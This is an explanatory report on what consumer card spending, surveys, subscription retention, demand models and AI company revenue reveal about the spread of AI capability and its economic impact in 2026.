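# What Consumer Spending and Usage Data Reveal About the Spread of AI Capability

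## What is being measured: capability, diffusion and economic impact

People who use AI systems leave records such as card payments for subscriptions, messages on company servers, hours of use reported in surveys, and the amounts they say they would need to be paid to give the tools up. Economists and AI forecasters study these records for early signs of AI's effect on the economy and to estimate how far the abilities of the best systems have spread into ordinary use.

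In late 2026, measures of AI capability, diffusion and economic impact look hard to reconcile. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. He found it working with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians had run it through several checkers by the next day, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). More than a billion people now use chatbots, but card records in *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) show that only 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026. US output per hour rose an ordinary 2.1% in the year to the third quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics,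 *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

All of these can be true at once, because a good deal has to happen between a proof and a productivity statistic.

### From capability to output per hour

A model that can match invoices to payments has no effect on a small accounting firm until a clerk has an account, opens it, and gives the model the whole month's matching instead of asking for help with one spreadsheet formula. The work then has to get faster or better. Even that may change little if the clerk spends the saved hours waiting for a manager's signature, so the firm also has to rearrange who does what. Its billings grow faster than its hours only after that.

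| Link | At the accounting firm | Data that observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model can match invoices correctly | Benchmarks, trials on real work |
| Access | The clerk has an account | Subscription payments, employer licences |
| Use | The clerk opens it this week | Weekly active users, surveys |
| Depth of use | The clerk hands over the whole month's matching | Usage logs: kinds of task, tokens, reasoning |
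| Task gains | Ten hours of work take four | Controlled experiments |
| Reorganization | The same staff serve more clients | Surveys of firms, hiring records |
| Output per hour | Billings grow faster than hours | Official productivity statistics |

*AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck by Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan based on work with Sayash Kapoor, presents a shorter version of this chain and pairs each stage with its own metric: benchmarks for new methods, "uplift studies" of how much a product helps its users, surveys for early adoption, and economic indicators for the final stage, when organizations adapt. Narayanan also thinks each stage has its own limits on how fast it can move. Products have to become reliable as well as capable, people have to learn to use them, and organizations and laws have to change, so he expects the transformation to take decades. *Lab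 vs. Life*, a Second Thoughts essay on the same framework, argues that earlier stages can advance only with feedback from later ones, so slow adoption can also hold back the products themselves.

There is evidence of gaps between measured capability, performance on real work and actual use. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that in November 2026 the research organization tried six models on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) compared a public collection of chatbot conversations with a test of AI agents on scenarios built from O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what each occupation does. It found that people used AI for a smaller share of work than the agents could do correctly. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability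 Overhang* (2026) reports that a subscriber at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much model reasoning as the median subscriber on the same plan.

### The terms, with small numbers

*Paid adoption* is the share of people who paid for an AI service at least once in a given period. If 500 people in a town of 1,000 use a chatbot in April and 30 of them pay for it, paid adoption is 3%, while the paying share of *users* is 6%. News reports often confuse these two ratios, though one can rise while the other falls.

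*Willingness to pay* (WTP) is the most a person would pay for a good, and *consumer surplus* is the value a good has to its users beyond what they pay. Suppose a chatbot has five potential users, whose WTP for a month of access is $200, $45, $25, $10 and $5. These amounts, ranked from high to low, form a demand curve, which shows how many people would buy at any price.

| WTP per month | Surplus at a price of $20 | Surplus at $8 | Surplus when free |
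|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $180 | $192 | $200 |
| $45 | $25 | $37 | $45 |
| $25 | $5 | $17 | $25 |
| $10 | does not buy | $2 | $10 |
| $5 | does not buy | does not buy | $5 |
| **Total surplus** | **$210** | **$248** | **$285** |
| Seller's revenue | $60 | $32 | $0 |
| Paid adoption | 60% | 80% | 0% |

The bottom rows show that revenue falls and the number of users grows at every step, while paid adoption rises and then falls sharply. Spending can therefore fall while use spreads. The mean willingness to pay is $57, above the median of $25, because one enthusiast accounts for 70% of the total value.

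*Willingness to accept* (WTA) is the least a person would take as compensation for giving up a good. The user who would pay $45 for the chatbot might want $90 to go without it for a month. Her answer can be higher because her budget limits what she can pay but not what she can ask for, and because people often mind losing something more than they would have enjoyed gaining it. *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) uses WTA to value chatbots because its respondents already have access. That is a reasonable choice, but the resulting sums are not estimates of what the companies could have collected.

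*GDP* is the market value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a period. If an accounting firm pays $30 for a monthly AI licence and charges a household $500 for a tax return, GDP rises by only $500, because the price of the tax return already covers the licence. A household that buys its own $20 subscription adds $20 to GDP, while a household on the free tier adds nothing directly, however much it uses AI.

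*Labor productivity* is output per hour worked. Ten accountants who work a total of 400 hours a week and produce $40,000 of output have a productivity of $100 an hour. Suppose that for a few months they spend 40 of those hours each week setting up AI tools and redesigning their procedures. Weekly output drops to $36,000 and measured productivity to $90 an hour, even though they still produce $100 for each hour of accounting. If the new procedures later raise weekly output to $44,000, productivity rises to $110 an hour. Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson calls this dip and later rise the productivity J-curve. It occurs because statisticians count the hours spent reorganizing but usually don't count the resulting improvements to the firm as output. Brynjolfsson estimates that firms make $9 or $10 of these intangible investments for each dollar they invest in tangible technology, according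 to the Richmond Fed article *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026).

### What a leading indicator has to do

Economists developed criteria for leading indicators while studying business cycles, the alternation of expansions and recessions. In 1938 Wesley Mitchell and Arthur Burns described an ideal indicator as one that would cover half a century or more, turn a fixed interval ahead of the economy (three months or, better, six), and move so smoothly that each change of direction was meaningful. Moore and Shiskin (1967), in *An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators*, turned criteria like these into six scores of up to 100 points each, including how promptly the figures appear and whether theory gives the series a real role in the cycle. For AI data, it is enough to ask whether a series moves before the outcome it is meant to predict, moves in the right direction, keeps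 a stable relation to that outcome, and rarely gives a false alarm.

Short records make an indicator's timing look better than it is. Moore and Shiskin give the example of unemployment among married men, which appeared to turn 15 months before business peaks, but that series began in 1954 and covered only two peaks. Longer records of total unemployment show a typical lead nearer four months. ChatGPT, the first mass-market chatbot, dates from late 2022, so every consumer series on generative AI is shorter than the series on married men.

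The J-curve makes it worth testing whether usage data can predict even the direction of change in productivity. If firms go through the J-curve's initial dip, a surge in serious use could come just before measured productivity weakens, and a forecaster who expected the two to rise together would conclude that the usage data had failed.

Most indicators fail to keep a stable relation with what they predict. Marcellino (2005), in the survey *Leading Indicators*, calls changes in how variables lead the economy "the biggest problem and challenge" for such forecasts. His main example is an index that James Stock and Mark Watson built in 1989, which gave heavy weight to financial variables that had worked very well in the 1980s and did poorly in the next two US recessions. He also reports that an established index lost much of its predictive power when researchers tested it on the figures available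 at the time instead of later, revised ones. AI products change faster than bond markets do. A 2023 subscription provided a chatbot, and a 2026 subscription may include an agent that works unattended, so a relation between subscriptions and output measured in 2023 may not hold in 2026.

If subscriptions jumped on ten occasions in a few years and productivity growth picked up after three of them, the other seven would be false alarms. *Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, judges a warning signal by the decision it is supposed to inform. By that standard, seven false alarms would be tolerable for a researcher choosing what to study next, but not for a finance ministry that redrew its budget after every jump.

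### Two different targets

Marcellino's survey starts with the choice of target, the variable that the indicator is supposed to lead. Discussions of AI adoption often skip this step and switch between two targets, the future economic impact of AI and the current capability of AI systems.

If spending on AI subscriptions doubles in a year, the economic impact depends on whether the new subscribers go on to produce more per hour, and how much later. To estimate capability from the same figure, we need to know why spending doubled. Models may have improved, but it is also possible that more people heard of the product or that the company raised its prices. Josh You and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI raise the same issue about AI companies' revenue in *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). They say that the outlook partly depends on whether growth comes from progress or from diffusion, and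 that revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while if model progress stopped tomorrow. If they are right, spending can rise without any improvement in capability. Capability can also improve without affecting consumer data. For example, AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without changing any measure of consumer spending or usage.

Falling prices also make spending data harder to interpret. In a September 2026 essay for Epoch AI, David Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of AI falls thirteenfold a year. At that rate, a customer whose spending doubles over the year is buying 26 times as much.

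Consumers react to model quality. Egan and colleagues found that switching between providers rises around major releases. This switching indicates that one company's model has pulled ahead of another's, but it gives little idea of how good the models are overall, and the leading models have mostly converged.

The sharpest disagreement is over what a gap between capability and use means. In Semafor's *AI’s challenge is not the tech, but the user* (2026), OpenAI's chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, attributes it to users, who he says give AI tasks that are too small or too big. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspects that talk of a gap is a way to avoid admitting that the product lacks a clear market fit. If Chatterji is right, consumer data understate what AI can do and much of the economic effect is still to come, whereas Evans's view implies that benchmarks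 overstate how useful the products are. OpenAI has a stake in Chatterji's explanation, but that doesn't make it wrong. His view would gain support if the same people used an unchanged product more deeply as they gained experience, and Evans's would if their use deepened only when a new product arrived.

### The case for and against watching consumers

The best reason to track consumer spending is speed. Banks and card companies record payments as they happen, while figures for output per hour come out quarterly and are later revised. Wells notes that a revision in early 2026 took 403,000 jobs out of US payroll growth for 2025 while output growth remained strong, which made productivity look better after the fact. Consumer data also show what people give up to use AI. A benchmark score shows that a model can do a task under test conditions, whereas a person who renews a $20 subscription pays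 for what the model does in practice, and even a free user gives up time. Usage data also keep up with the technology. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends tracking adoption because most productivity studies have tested tools well behind the frontier. However, the indicators it suggests are mostly about work: deployment in companies, the share of developers who use AI assistants, and how often people use AI for each type of task.

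Free tiers are the most obvious objection to using consumer spending to measure diffusion. Evans estimates that at least 90% of chatbot users do not pay. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT's paying users grew from 6 million to 20 million between January 2024 and April 2025, while its total users grew from 110 million to 500 million. The paying share therefore fell from about 5.5% to 4% even as use spread very quickly, so it can be a misleading measure of diffusion.

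Employer licences are a larger source of error in forecasts of economic impact. Egan and colleagues leave enterprise purchases out of their card data, so a worker who cancels a personal subscription because her company now provides one is counted as a lost customer, just as AI enters the part of the economy that productivity statistics cover.

Consumer usage data also include leisure use, which may be worth a lot to the people who enjoy it and belongs in consumer surplus, but adds nothing to output per hour. When an early survey put use of generative AI at about 40% of US adults, Narayanan objected that the figure would include someone who had asked ChatGPT for one limerick in the past month, as Fortune (2024) reported. The same survey put AI-assisted work at only 0.5% to 3.5% of all work hours. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, who ran the survey, likewise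 says that the economic impact depends on the speed and intensity of adoption. Work and leisure use are also hard to separate. In the March 2026 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, 48.6% of people who used AI chatbots said they used them for work, and a monthly payment looks the same on a card statement whether the subscription is used for work or leisure.

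## Bank and card records of who pays for AI

When someone subscribes to ChatGPT, their bank records the date, the amount and a short text that names the merchant. Unlike survey answers, these records don't depend on people's memory. Economists have searched billions of them for payments to AI companies. They agree that only a small minority of people pay, but their data seem to conflict on how fast that minority is growing and how long subscribers stay.

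### How a transaction panel works

Researchers first look for merchant names they can link to an AI provider. They then add up how much each consumer (or household) paid each provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, each month. The number of payers each month measures paid adoption. Because the same consumers reappear every month, researchers can also see who stopped paying, who switched to a rival, and who paid two companies at once, which economists call multihoming.

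A panel covers only the accounts that one bank or payments company handles. If 4 of 100 people pay for a chatbot and one of them uses a card from another bank, the panel will show 3%. To limit this error, researchers drop consumers who seldom use the cards in the panel. Egan and colleagues began with 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions from the payments company Fiserv, covering January 2021 to April 2026. Their main analysis keeps only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions, which leaves 82 million consumers. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that this filter makes the panel likelier to include a person's main card. The filter probably adds a smaller error in the other direction, because it also drops some people who have little money or prefer cash, and they are less likely to subscribe to anything.

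Bank and card records miss some AI subscriptions. When someone subscribes inside an iPhone app, the bank's record names Apple rather than the AI company. Someone who buys a year's access in one payment appears in only one month of that year, unless the researchers spread the payment out. A family that shares one login counts as one payer. Card panels also leave out free use and employers' licences. Nearly all of these gaps lower the count, so the share of people with a matching payment is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate of how many have paid access.

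Two of the paper's four authors have ties to Fiserv, which supplied the data. Vincent Yao is a paid consultant to the company, and he and Mark Egan are unpaid members of its advisory council. Yao states that Fiserv did not direct the design or the analysis. Fiserv has no obvious stake in how many people pay for chatbots, so these ties matter less than OpenAI's stake in its own usage reports.

### Who pays, and how much

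In April 2026, 2.4% of consumers in the Fiserv panel paid OpenAI, 0.5% paid Anthropic, and 2.9% paid at least one of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The OpenAI and Anthropic shares already add up to 2.9%, and Google and xAI also have subscribers, so some people must pay for more than one service. Nearly all payers were on plans that cost $30 a month or less. Consumers who earn over $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay as those who earn under $50,000, and people under 55 were 1.8 times as likely as older people. These gaps are modest for a new technology, and paying for AI is rare even among high earners.

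Bank of America's customers look similar. About 3% of its households paid for AI services in early 2026, and the median payer spent $20 a month, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026). About 60% of paying households spent $20 or less, and 7% spent more than $100. The share spending $21 to $40 has grown by half since 2024. Households in this tier may not have a better plan, since two cheap subscriptions or a single $20 plan plus sales tax would also put them there.

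PNC, another large US bank, finds that about 2% of households pay for AI, up roughly 155% in a year, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. PNC's senior economist, Brian LeBlanc, compares this with the roughly 25% of consumers who pay for streaming. The bank also finds that 5% of households spend money on sports betting apps.

Nikhil Datta, Peter Lambert and Patrick Schneider used British bank and card transactions in *Who Pays for AI?*. They estimate that one British adult in 20 has a personal AI subscription and that the market has grown from almost nothing in early 2023 to £1 billion a year, according to the University of Warwick's *UK's AI subscription surge*. With about 55 million adults in Britain, that is roughly £30 a month per subscriber. This is more than a standard plan costs, so a minority on expensive plans must be raising the average.

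The concentration may be stronger in the United States. In a panel from the data firm YipitData, published by the venture investor a16z, paid adoption was 4.5% and the top 1% of payers spent close to $900 a month. If one person in a group of 100 payers spent $900 a month and the other 99 spent $20 each, that person would account for 31% of the group's spending. Total spending can therefore rise quickly when a few people buy far more, even if the number of payers hardly changes.

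The British study has the best evidence on how the group of payers is changing. Men outnumbered women three to one among the earliest subscribers, but by 2026 the ratio had fallen to 1.2 to one. Early subscribers earned 70% more than the average worker, while recent ones earn 30% more. Subscription rates still differ greatly by occupation, at 16% for people in office-based roles and 2.5% for nurses and midwives. Datta interprets the link between jobs and subscriptions to mean that people buy these tools partly to use at work, so some of this "consumer" spending is workers paying for their own equipment.

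Bank of America found a similar broadening by income. In February, median AI spending grew more than twice as fast among households earning $75,000 to $125,000 as among richer ones. Payments are spreading beyond early adopters, though from a very low base.

### Why the counts differ

| Source | Who counts as the unit | Share paying | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and colleagues | US consumers with 20 or more transactions a month | 2.9% (April 2026) | |
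| Bank of America Institute | The bank's US households | About 3% (early 2026) | Up 38% on the 2024 average |
| PNC, in CBS News | US households | About 2% | Up 155% in a year |
| YipitData | US panel | 4.5% | |
| *Who Pays for AI?* | UK adults | About 5% | Doubling each year |

The first two rows differ more than they appear to. The United States has about two adults per household, so if 2.9% of adults paid and each lived in a different household, nearly 6% of households would contain a payer. Bank of America finds half that share and PNC a third, even though Bank of America searches for a wider range of AI products than the Fiserv study does. A likely reason is that households often use a second bank, and the first bank's data omits subscriptions charged there. The threshold of 20 transactions removes more customers whose spending is only partly recorded than Bank of America's threshold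 of five does.

The British estimate is higher partly because Datta, Lambert and Schneider add an estimate of app store subscriptions. They also count standalone AI products in general, while the 2.9% covers only four companies. Timing explains a little more of the gap, because 2.9% in April becomes about 3.4% by July if the number of American payers doubles every year, as it does in Britain. The rest could come from the app stores and the longer product list, or Britons may be more willing to pay.

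OpenAI's subscriber total suggests that American card data miss many subscribers. OpenAI has about 50 million subscribers worldwide, according to Michigan Public (2026). If 2.4% of all US adults paid OpenAI, that would be about 6.5 million people, or an eighth of the total. That share seems low for the company's home market, which is also one of the richest. The comparison is rough because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many subscribers each country has. Still, missing app-store payments would explain such a gap.

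The growth rates are harder to reconcile than the levels, and they matter more for forecasting, because a panel that always misses half of the payers can still give the right growth rate. One estimate is 38% growth since 2024, and another is 155% in one year. Consumer Edge's *AI goes mainstream as adoption doubles yet the income spread widens* is closer to the higher estimate, with card data showing that the share of cardholders who pay for AI roughly doubled in a year.

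Bank of America's definition probably accounts for much of the difference. It covers any digital tool that uses AI, including features inside broader applications, and some of those products had paying customers before chatbots did. If 100 households paid for AI in 2024, 70 for older tools and 30 for chatbots, and the chatbot group then grew to 68 while the older group stayed the same size, the total would rise by 38% while the number of chatbot payers more than doubled. The bank's broader statistics mix AI with even more products. Bank of America Institute's *Consumers subscribe to more spending* (2026) reports that spending on "reading and information" subscriptions rose 61% in a year among Gen Z, but that category combines AI with newspapers, magazines and audiobooks, and makes up only 7% of subscription spending.

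Surveys show much higher numbers of people with paid AI plans than any card panel. In the chatbot valuation survey mentioned earlier, about a quarter of AI users report access to a paid plan. With around 115 million adult users, that would be some 29 million Americans, compared with fewer than 8 million if 2.9% of all adults pay. Most of the difference is probably people who have access to a plan that someone else pays for. If a university buys licences for 10,000 students, all of them could report a paid plan in a survey, but none would appear as subscribers in card data. The same is true of an employee with a company account or a teenager on a parent's subscription. Some respondents may also be mistaken about which plan they have. The survey is more useful for measuring diffusion, since a student with a university licence can use the stronger models without paying for them. The card panel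 is better evidence of how many people think a subscription is worth their own money.

### Do subscribers stay?

Egan and colleagues find that only 20% to 45% of a provider's customers are still subscribed after a year. By contrast, PNC says that AI subscriptions are "getting stickier", with an average length of seven months, and concludes that people find lasting value in them rather than trying them for a month or two.

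The two findings are compatible, because a service can lose more than half its customers in a year and still have an average subscription of seven months. According to *Harvard Study* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the paper, 77% of OpenAI's first-time subscribers were still paying after one month, 65% after three, 55% after six and about 45% after twelve. If retention fell in a straight line between those points, the average new subscriber would make a little over seven monthly payments in the first year.

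The same figures also show how subscribers can seem unlikely to cancel. OpenAI loses 23% of new customers in the first month, but only about 3% a month in the second half of their first year. Those who remain after six months have found a use for the product. A bank whose AI subscribers are mostly past the first few months will see few cancellations, and its average cancellation rate will fall as that group grows, even if each new set of customers cancels at the same rates as the last.

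Different definitions of retention may add to the gap. If 55 of 100 ChatGPT subscribers cancel within a year and 15 of them now pay for Claude, OpenAI's retention is 45%, but 60 of the 100 still pay for AI. OpenAI's retention is the right figure for an investor in the company, but the 60 is more useful for studying diffusion, because low retention at each company does not show that people are giving up on AI. Customers who cancel may also come back after a few months or move to a licence from their employer.

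AI companies keep fewer customers than most subscription businesses. Faisal reports that Netflix and Spotify retain about 70% of subscribers after a year in the Fiserv data. Lisa (2026), in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI*, cites 91% for business software but notes that this figure is not directly comparable. It measures revenue from companies, not the number of people who stay.

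High retention can also reflect inertia rather than a valuable product, because most subscriptions renew until the customer cancels. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found that cancellations were much higher in months when a customer's card was replaced and they had to renew actively. They estimate that this inertia roughly doubles sellers' revenue on average. Some of Netflix's 70% may therefore be people who forgot to cancel. Chatbot subscribers seem more attentive, so their spending is less dependable for the companies but more informative for economists, because a renewal is more likely to reflect a decision.

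### A model of who buys what

Egan and colleagues want to know how much power AI companies have over prices, which the raw records cannot show. If many people pay for both ChatGPT and Claude, it may be because having one makes the other more useful, or because some people like AI enough to buy several products. In the first case, a price rise at OpenAI would also hurt Anthropic, while in the second the two companies could still be close rivals.

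To separate these cases, the paper uses a demand model that builds on work by the economist Matthew Gentzkow from 2007. Each consumer chooses a bundle: no paid service, one service, or several. The value of a bundle with two services has three parts:

*value of both = value of the first alone + value of the second alone + interaction*

The interaction is positive if the services are complements and negative if they are substitutes. The consumer picks the bundle whose value exceeds its price by the most. In a made-up example, a consumer values ChatGPT at $30 a month and Claude at $28, and each costs $20. The interaction is −$20 because ChatGPT can already do most of what Claude can do for this person. Then Anthropic releases a better model, and Claude's value rises to $35. Later OpenAI catches up, and ChatGPT's value rises to $37.

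| Bundle | Left over at the start | After Claude improves | After ChatGPT improves too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| ChatGPT only | **$10** | $10 | $17 |
| Claude only | $8 | **$15** | $15 |
| Both | −$2 | $5 | $12 |

The consumer starts with ChatGPT, moves to Claude, and moves back. She never buys both.

To estimate the model, the researchers work backward from the observed choices to the values, interactions and price sensitivity that best explain them. They can do this because they follow the same people over time. If people who start paying for Claude tend to drop ChatGPT soon afterwards, the two are substitutes, even if both are popular with the same enthusiasts. If a new Claude subscriber becomes more likely to keep ChatGPT, they are complements. One month of data would not be enough to distinguish the two cases, since it would show only that some people pay for both.

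The estimates suggest that consumers treat AI providers as substitutes. People differ a lot in how much they value AI in general and much less in which company they prefer, so someone who values ChatGPT highly tends to value Claude highly too. A Chinese report on the paper, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), puts the correlation between preferences for OpenAI and Anthropic at 0.89. Multihoming is still common but has declined as each provider's product has come to do more, and payers as a whole are moving towards one subscription. The attorney Jonathan Gropper, quoted by Lisa, thinks advanced users carry several subscriptions the way a mechanic owns several screwdrivers. He may well be right, but advanced users are a small part of the market.

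Consumers are also very sensitive to price. According to both Faisal and 凤凰网, the estimates imply that a 10% price increase would cut demand by 46%, an elasticity (the percentage change in quantity for each 1% change in price) of about −4.6. Strictly, elasticity describes small changes, and if it stayed at −4.6 throughout a 10% increase, demand would fall by about 35%. Either drop is large enough that raising the price would reduce revenue.

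This elasticity gives a rough limit on profit. In the standard model of price competition, a company that sells one product charges a markup, as a share of its price, equal to one divided by the elasticity. An elasticity of 4.6 gives a markup of about 22%, so a $20 subscription would bring in about $4.35 more than the cost of serving one more customer. Companies in a young market may accept less to win customers, and LeBlanc suspects that current prices are unusually low, so the 22% is only a guide to the markup that competition allows.

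The price elasticity for one provider counts people who switch to a rival as well as those who stop paying for AI. If OpenAI alone raised its price to $22, Claude would look cheaper and many subscribers would switch. If all four companies raised prices by 10% together, switching would save nothing, and fewer people would probably leave, given the strong general taste for AI. But subscribers could still go back to the free tiers, which limits how much even a cartel of all four could charge.

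The paper combines this demand side with a model of how providers set prices to estimate the total surplus and how it divides between companies and customers. It concludes that customers will keep a large share unless the models come to differ more in quality. Nordqvist rightly adds that this forecast comes from a model whose assumptions may not hold as the products change. Someone who has had a chatbot connected to her email and files for two years may find it much harder to leave than subscribers did in 2025. Lisa reports that Google has begun to connect Gemini to Gmail, Google Photos, YouTube and Search, which could make customers more attached to one provider in this way.

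### New models and switching

凤凰网 reports that in the Fiserv data, when OpenAI or Anthropic released a stronger model, the share of users who switched to it or renewed rose by about 25% that month and 23% the next. This appears to be a relative increase, so if 4 of 100 people switch or renew in a normal month, 5 would in the month of a release. Subscribers clearly respond to new models, but most don't switch.

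Claude's rise in early 2026 is the most striking case, and it appears in three sets of records from two countries. Faisal reports that the share of US consumers who paid Anthropic tripled between January and April 2026, after the release of Claude 4.6. In Britain, Claude's share of subscription spending rose from 7% in December 2025 to 29% in July 2026, while ChatGPT's fell from 74% to 53%. The New Consumer (2026), using Consumer Edge's US card data, found that spending on Claude began to rise sharply around the end of 2025. Claude had far fewer paying users than ChatGPT, but they spent much more per person.

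It is less clear how much of this came from people switching from ChatGPT to Claude. Claude's share of the British market rose by 22 percentage points, almost exactly what ChatGPT lost, but the total market was growing too. If spending grew as fast as the number of subscribers, which doubles every year, the British market grew by about 50% over those seven months. ChatGPT's revenue would then have risen by about 7% even as its share fell from 74% to 53%, while Claude's revenue would have grown sixfold.

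This may also explain why a study of app stores reached a different conclusion from the study of card data. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future*, listed by the Robert H. Smith School of Business at the University of Maryland, examined seven AI assistants in the iOS and Android stores from May 2023 to December 2025. Major launches tended to coincide with growth in the whole category, with little sign that the leading models took users from each other. App store data include many people who use free versions, and adding a second free app costs nothing, while a second paid subscription costs another $20. Both studies can be right if a launch brings new people to AI and also leads some paying users to switch.

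PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* reports that OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense set off a measurable rise in ChatGPT uninstalls in February 2026, and that Claude reached first place in the US App Store that month after Anthropic publicly declined a similar contract. Anthropic released Claude 4.6 at about the same time. Card data show when people started to pay Anthropic but not why, so the surge in payments should not be attributed entirely to the new model.

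### What the payments say about capability

Even if quality caused most of the surge, the surge shows only that Claude had gained on ChatGPT. In the made-up example above, the consumer pays $20 at every stage, although both products are worth $7 more to her by the end. Her gain from the subscription rises from $10 to $17. None of the improvement appears in the companies' combined revenue, because each company has a rival that matches its progress and that she considers nearly as good.

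ChatGPT Plus has cost $20 a month since OpenAI introduced it in early 2023. Over the same period, AI systems went from making frequent mistakes in school algebra to proving famous conjectures. The median household in Bank of America's data still pays $20. When the price hardly changes, growth in consumer spending comes mostly from new subscribers and partly from people who move to expensive plans, so it only partly measures the spread of AI capability.

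The gap between spending and capability should be widest when progress is fast and several companies keep pace with each other. A company can charge a high price for a capability that no one else offers, but once three others offer it, the price falls towards the cost of supplying it. Since the leading models have mostly converged, low spending on AI, including the 2.9% figure, is very weak evidence that the models are poor. It would also be a mistake to attribute all of the low spending to competition. Close substitutes explain why prices stay low, but not why most users find the free version good enough, and some of those users may have no task for which a better model would help.

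Spending on the most expensive plans may reveal more about AI capability than total spending does. Someone who pays $100 or more a month has usually reached the limits of a cheaper plan and is buying more work from the model. The 7% of paying households that spend more than $100, and the top 1% in YipitData's panel, probably make the most use of what the best systems can do. The British study finds that part of Claude's growth comes from expensive plans, particularly among technical and professional workers. On mobile devices in the United States, Claude's average revenue per user rose from under $0.50 in September 2025 to $2.76 in May 2026, according to PYMNTS. But even in this group, spending misses much of the change because the fee is flat. Yumei Dou of InAI Capital, whom Lisa quotes, says that "usage per customer is surging" while competition caps the price, so a subscriber may double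 the work she gives the model without paying more.

Consumer payments would give a strong signal about capability in one case, where a company built a model that rivals could not match for a year or more. That company could raise its price and keep its customers, and both would appear in card records within a month or two. Egan and colleagues allow for this possibility and find no such lead in their data, which end in April 2026, before the GPT-6 and Claude 5 generations.

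## AI companies' revenue and token sales

Card records cover only consumer spending. An AI company's accounts also include revenue from firms that license its chatbot for their staff and from developers who build its models into other software. Those customers now account for about half of OpenAI's revenue and most of Anthropic's.

### What makes revenue move

For a company that sells to all of these groups, monthly revenue is

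*revenue = users × share paying × average price + business and developer sales*

Developers usually pay by the token, which is a word or piece of a word that the model reads or writes. The table below shows two possible paths for a made-up company that starts with revenue of $200 million a month.

| | At the start | Revenue doubles, users flat | Use doubles, revenue falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 100 million | 200 million |
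| Share paying | 5% | 6% | 2.5% |
| Average price per month | $20 | $25 | $18 |
| Consumer revenue | $100 million | $150 million | $90 million |
| Tokens sold to businesses | 20 trillion | 50 trillion | 40 trillion |
| Price per million tokens | $5 | $5 | $2 |
| Business and developer revenue | $100 million | $250 million | $80 million |
| **Total revenue** | **$200 million** | **$400 million** | **$170 million** |

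In the middle column, nobody new starts using AI. Some free users upgrade, some subscribers move to more expensive plans, and businesses buy 2.5 times as many tokens, perhaps for software that runs unattended overnight. In the last column, the company improves its free version and cuts its token price to match a rival. Twice as many people use the chatbot and businesses buy twice as many tokens, but revenue falls by 15%. Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that AI use had spread in the middle column and declined in the last.

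OpenAI's actual figures fit the formula only loosely. It has more than 100 million paying users and earns about half its revenue from consumers, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). With total revenue of $10 billion a quarter, consumer revenue comes to about $17 a month per paying user. But if the 100 million includes employees on company plans, each consumer pays more. With the 50 million subscribers that Michigan Public reported, the average would be about $33. Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, runs to over 300 pages but gives no count of users or paying subscribers, according to 华尔街见闻's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了*.

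### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and from whom

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.38 billion a year earlier, according to the company filing cited in Anadolu Ajansı's *Anthropic, üçüncü çeyrekte yaklaşık 17 milyar dolar gelir elde etti*. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from journalists' sources and documents they have seen. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier.

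Anthropic and OpenAI count some sales differently. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a firm buys $100 of Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, Anthropic books the whole $100 as revenue and lists the partner's cut as a sales expense. OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales. The difference could be large, because about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through those three clouds, up from 11% in 2023.

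The prospectus puts an upper limit on Anthropic's payments to cloud partners. Anthropic spent $3.8 billion on sales and marketing in the first half of 2026, which includes these payments as well as advertising, staff and computing for free users. Its revenue was $16.3 billion, so even if all the sales and marketing spending had gone to the cloud partners, Anthropic would have kept 77% of its reported revenue. The same share of third-quarter revenue is about $13 billion, still more than OpenAI earned.

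Consumers account for a shrinking share of OpenAI's revenue. They supplied about 75% in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026, according to estimates that Egan and colleagues cite, and about half by the third quarter. 凤凰网 adds that OpenAI's business sales doubled between the second and third quarters. Since total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, business sales must have risen from roughly $2.5 billion to $5 billion, and consumer sales from roughly $4.2 billion to $5 billion. Business customers therefore accounted for about three quarters of the growth, while consumer revenue rose by about a fifth.

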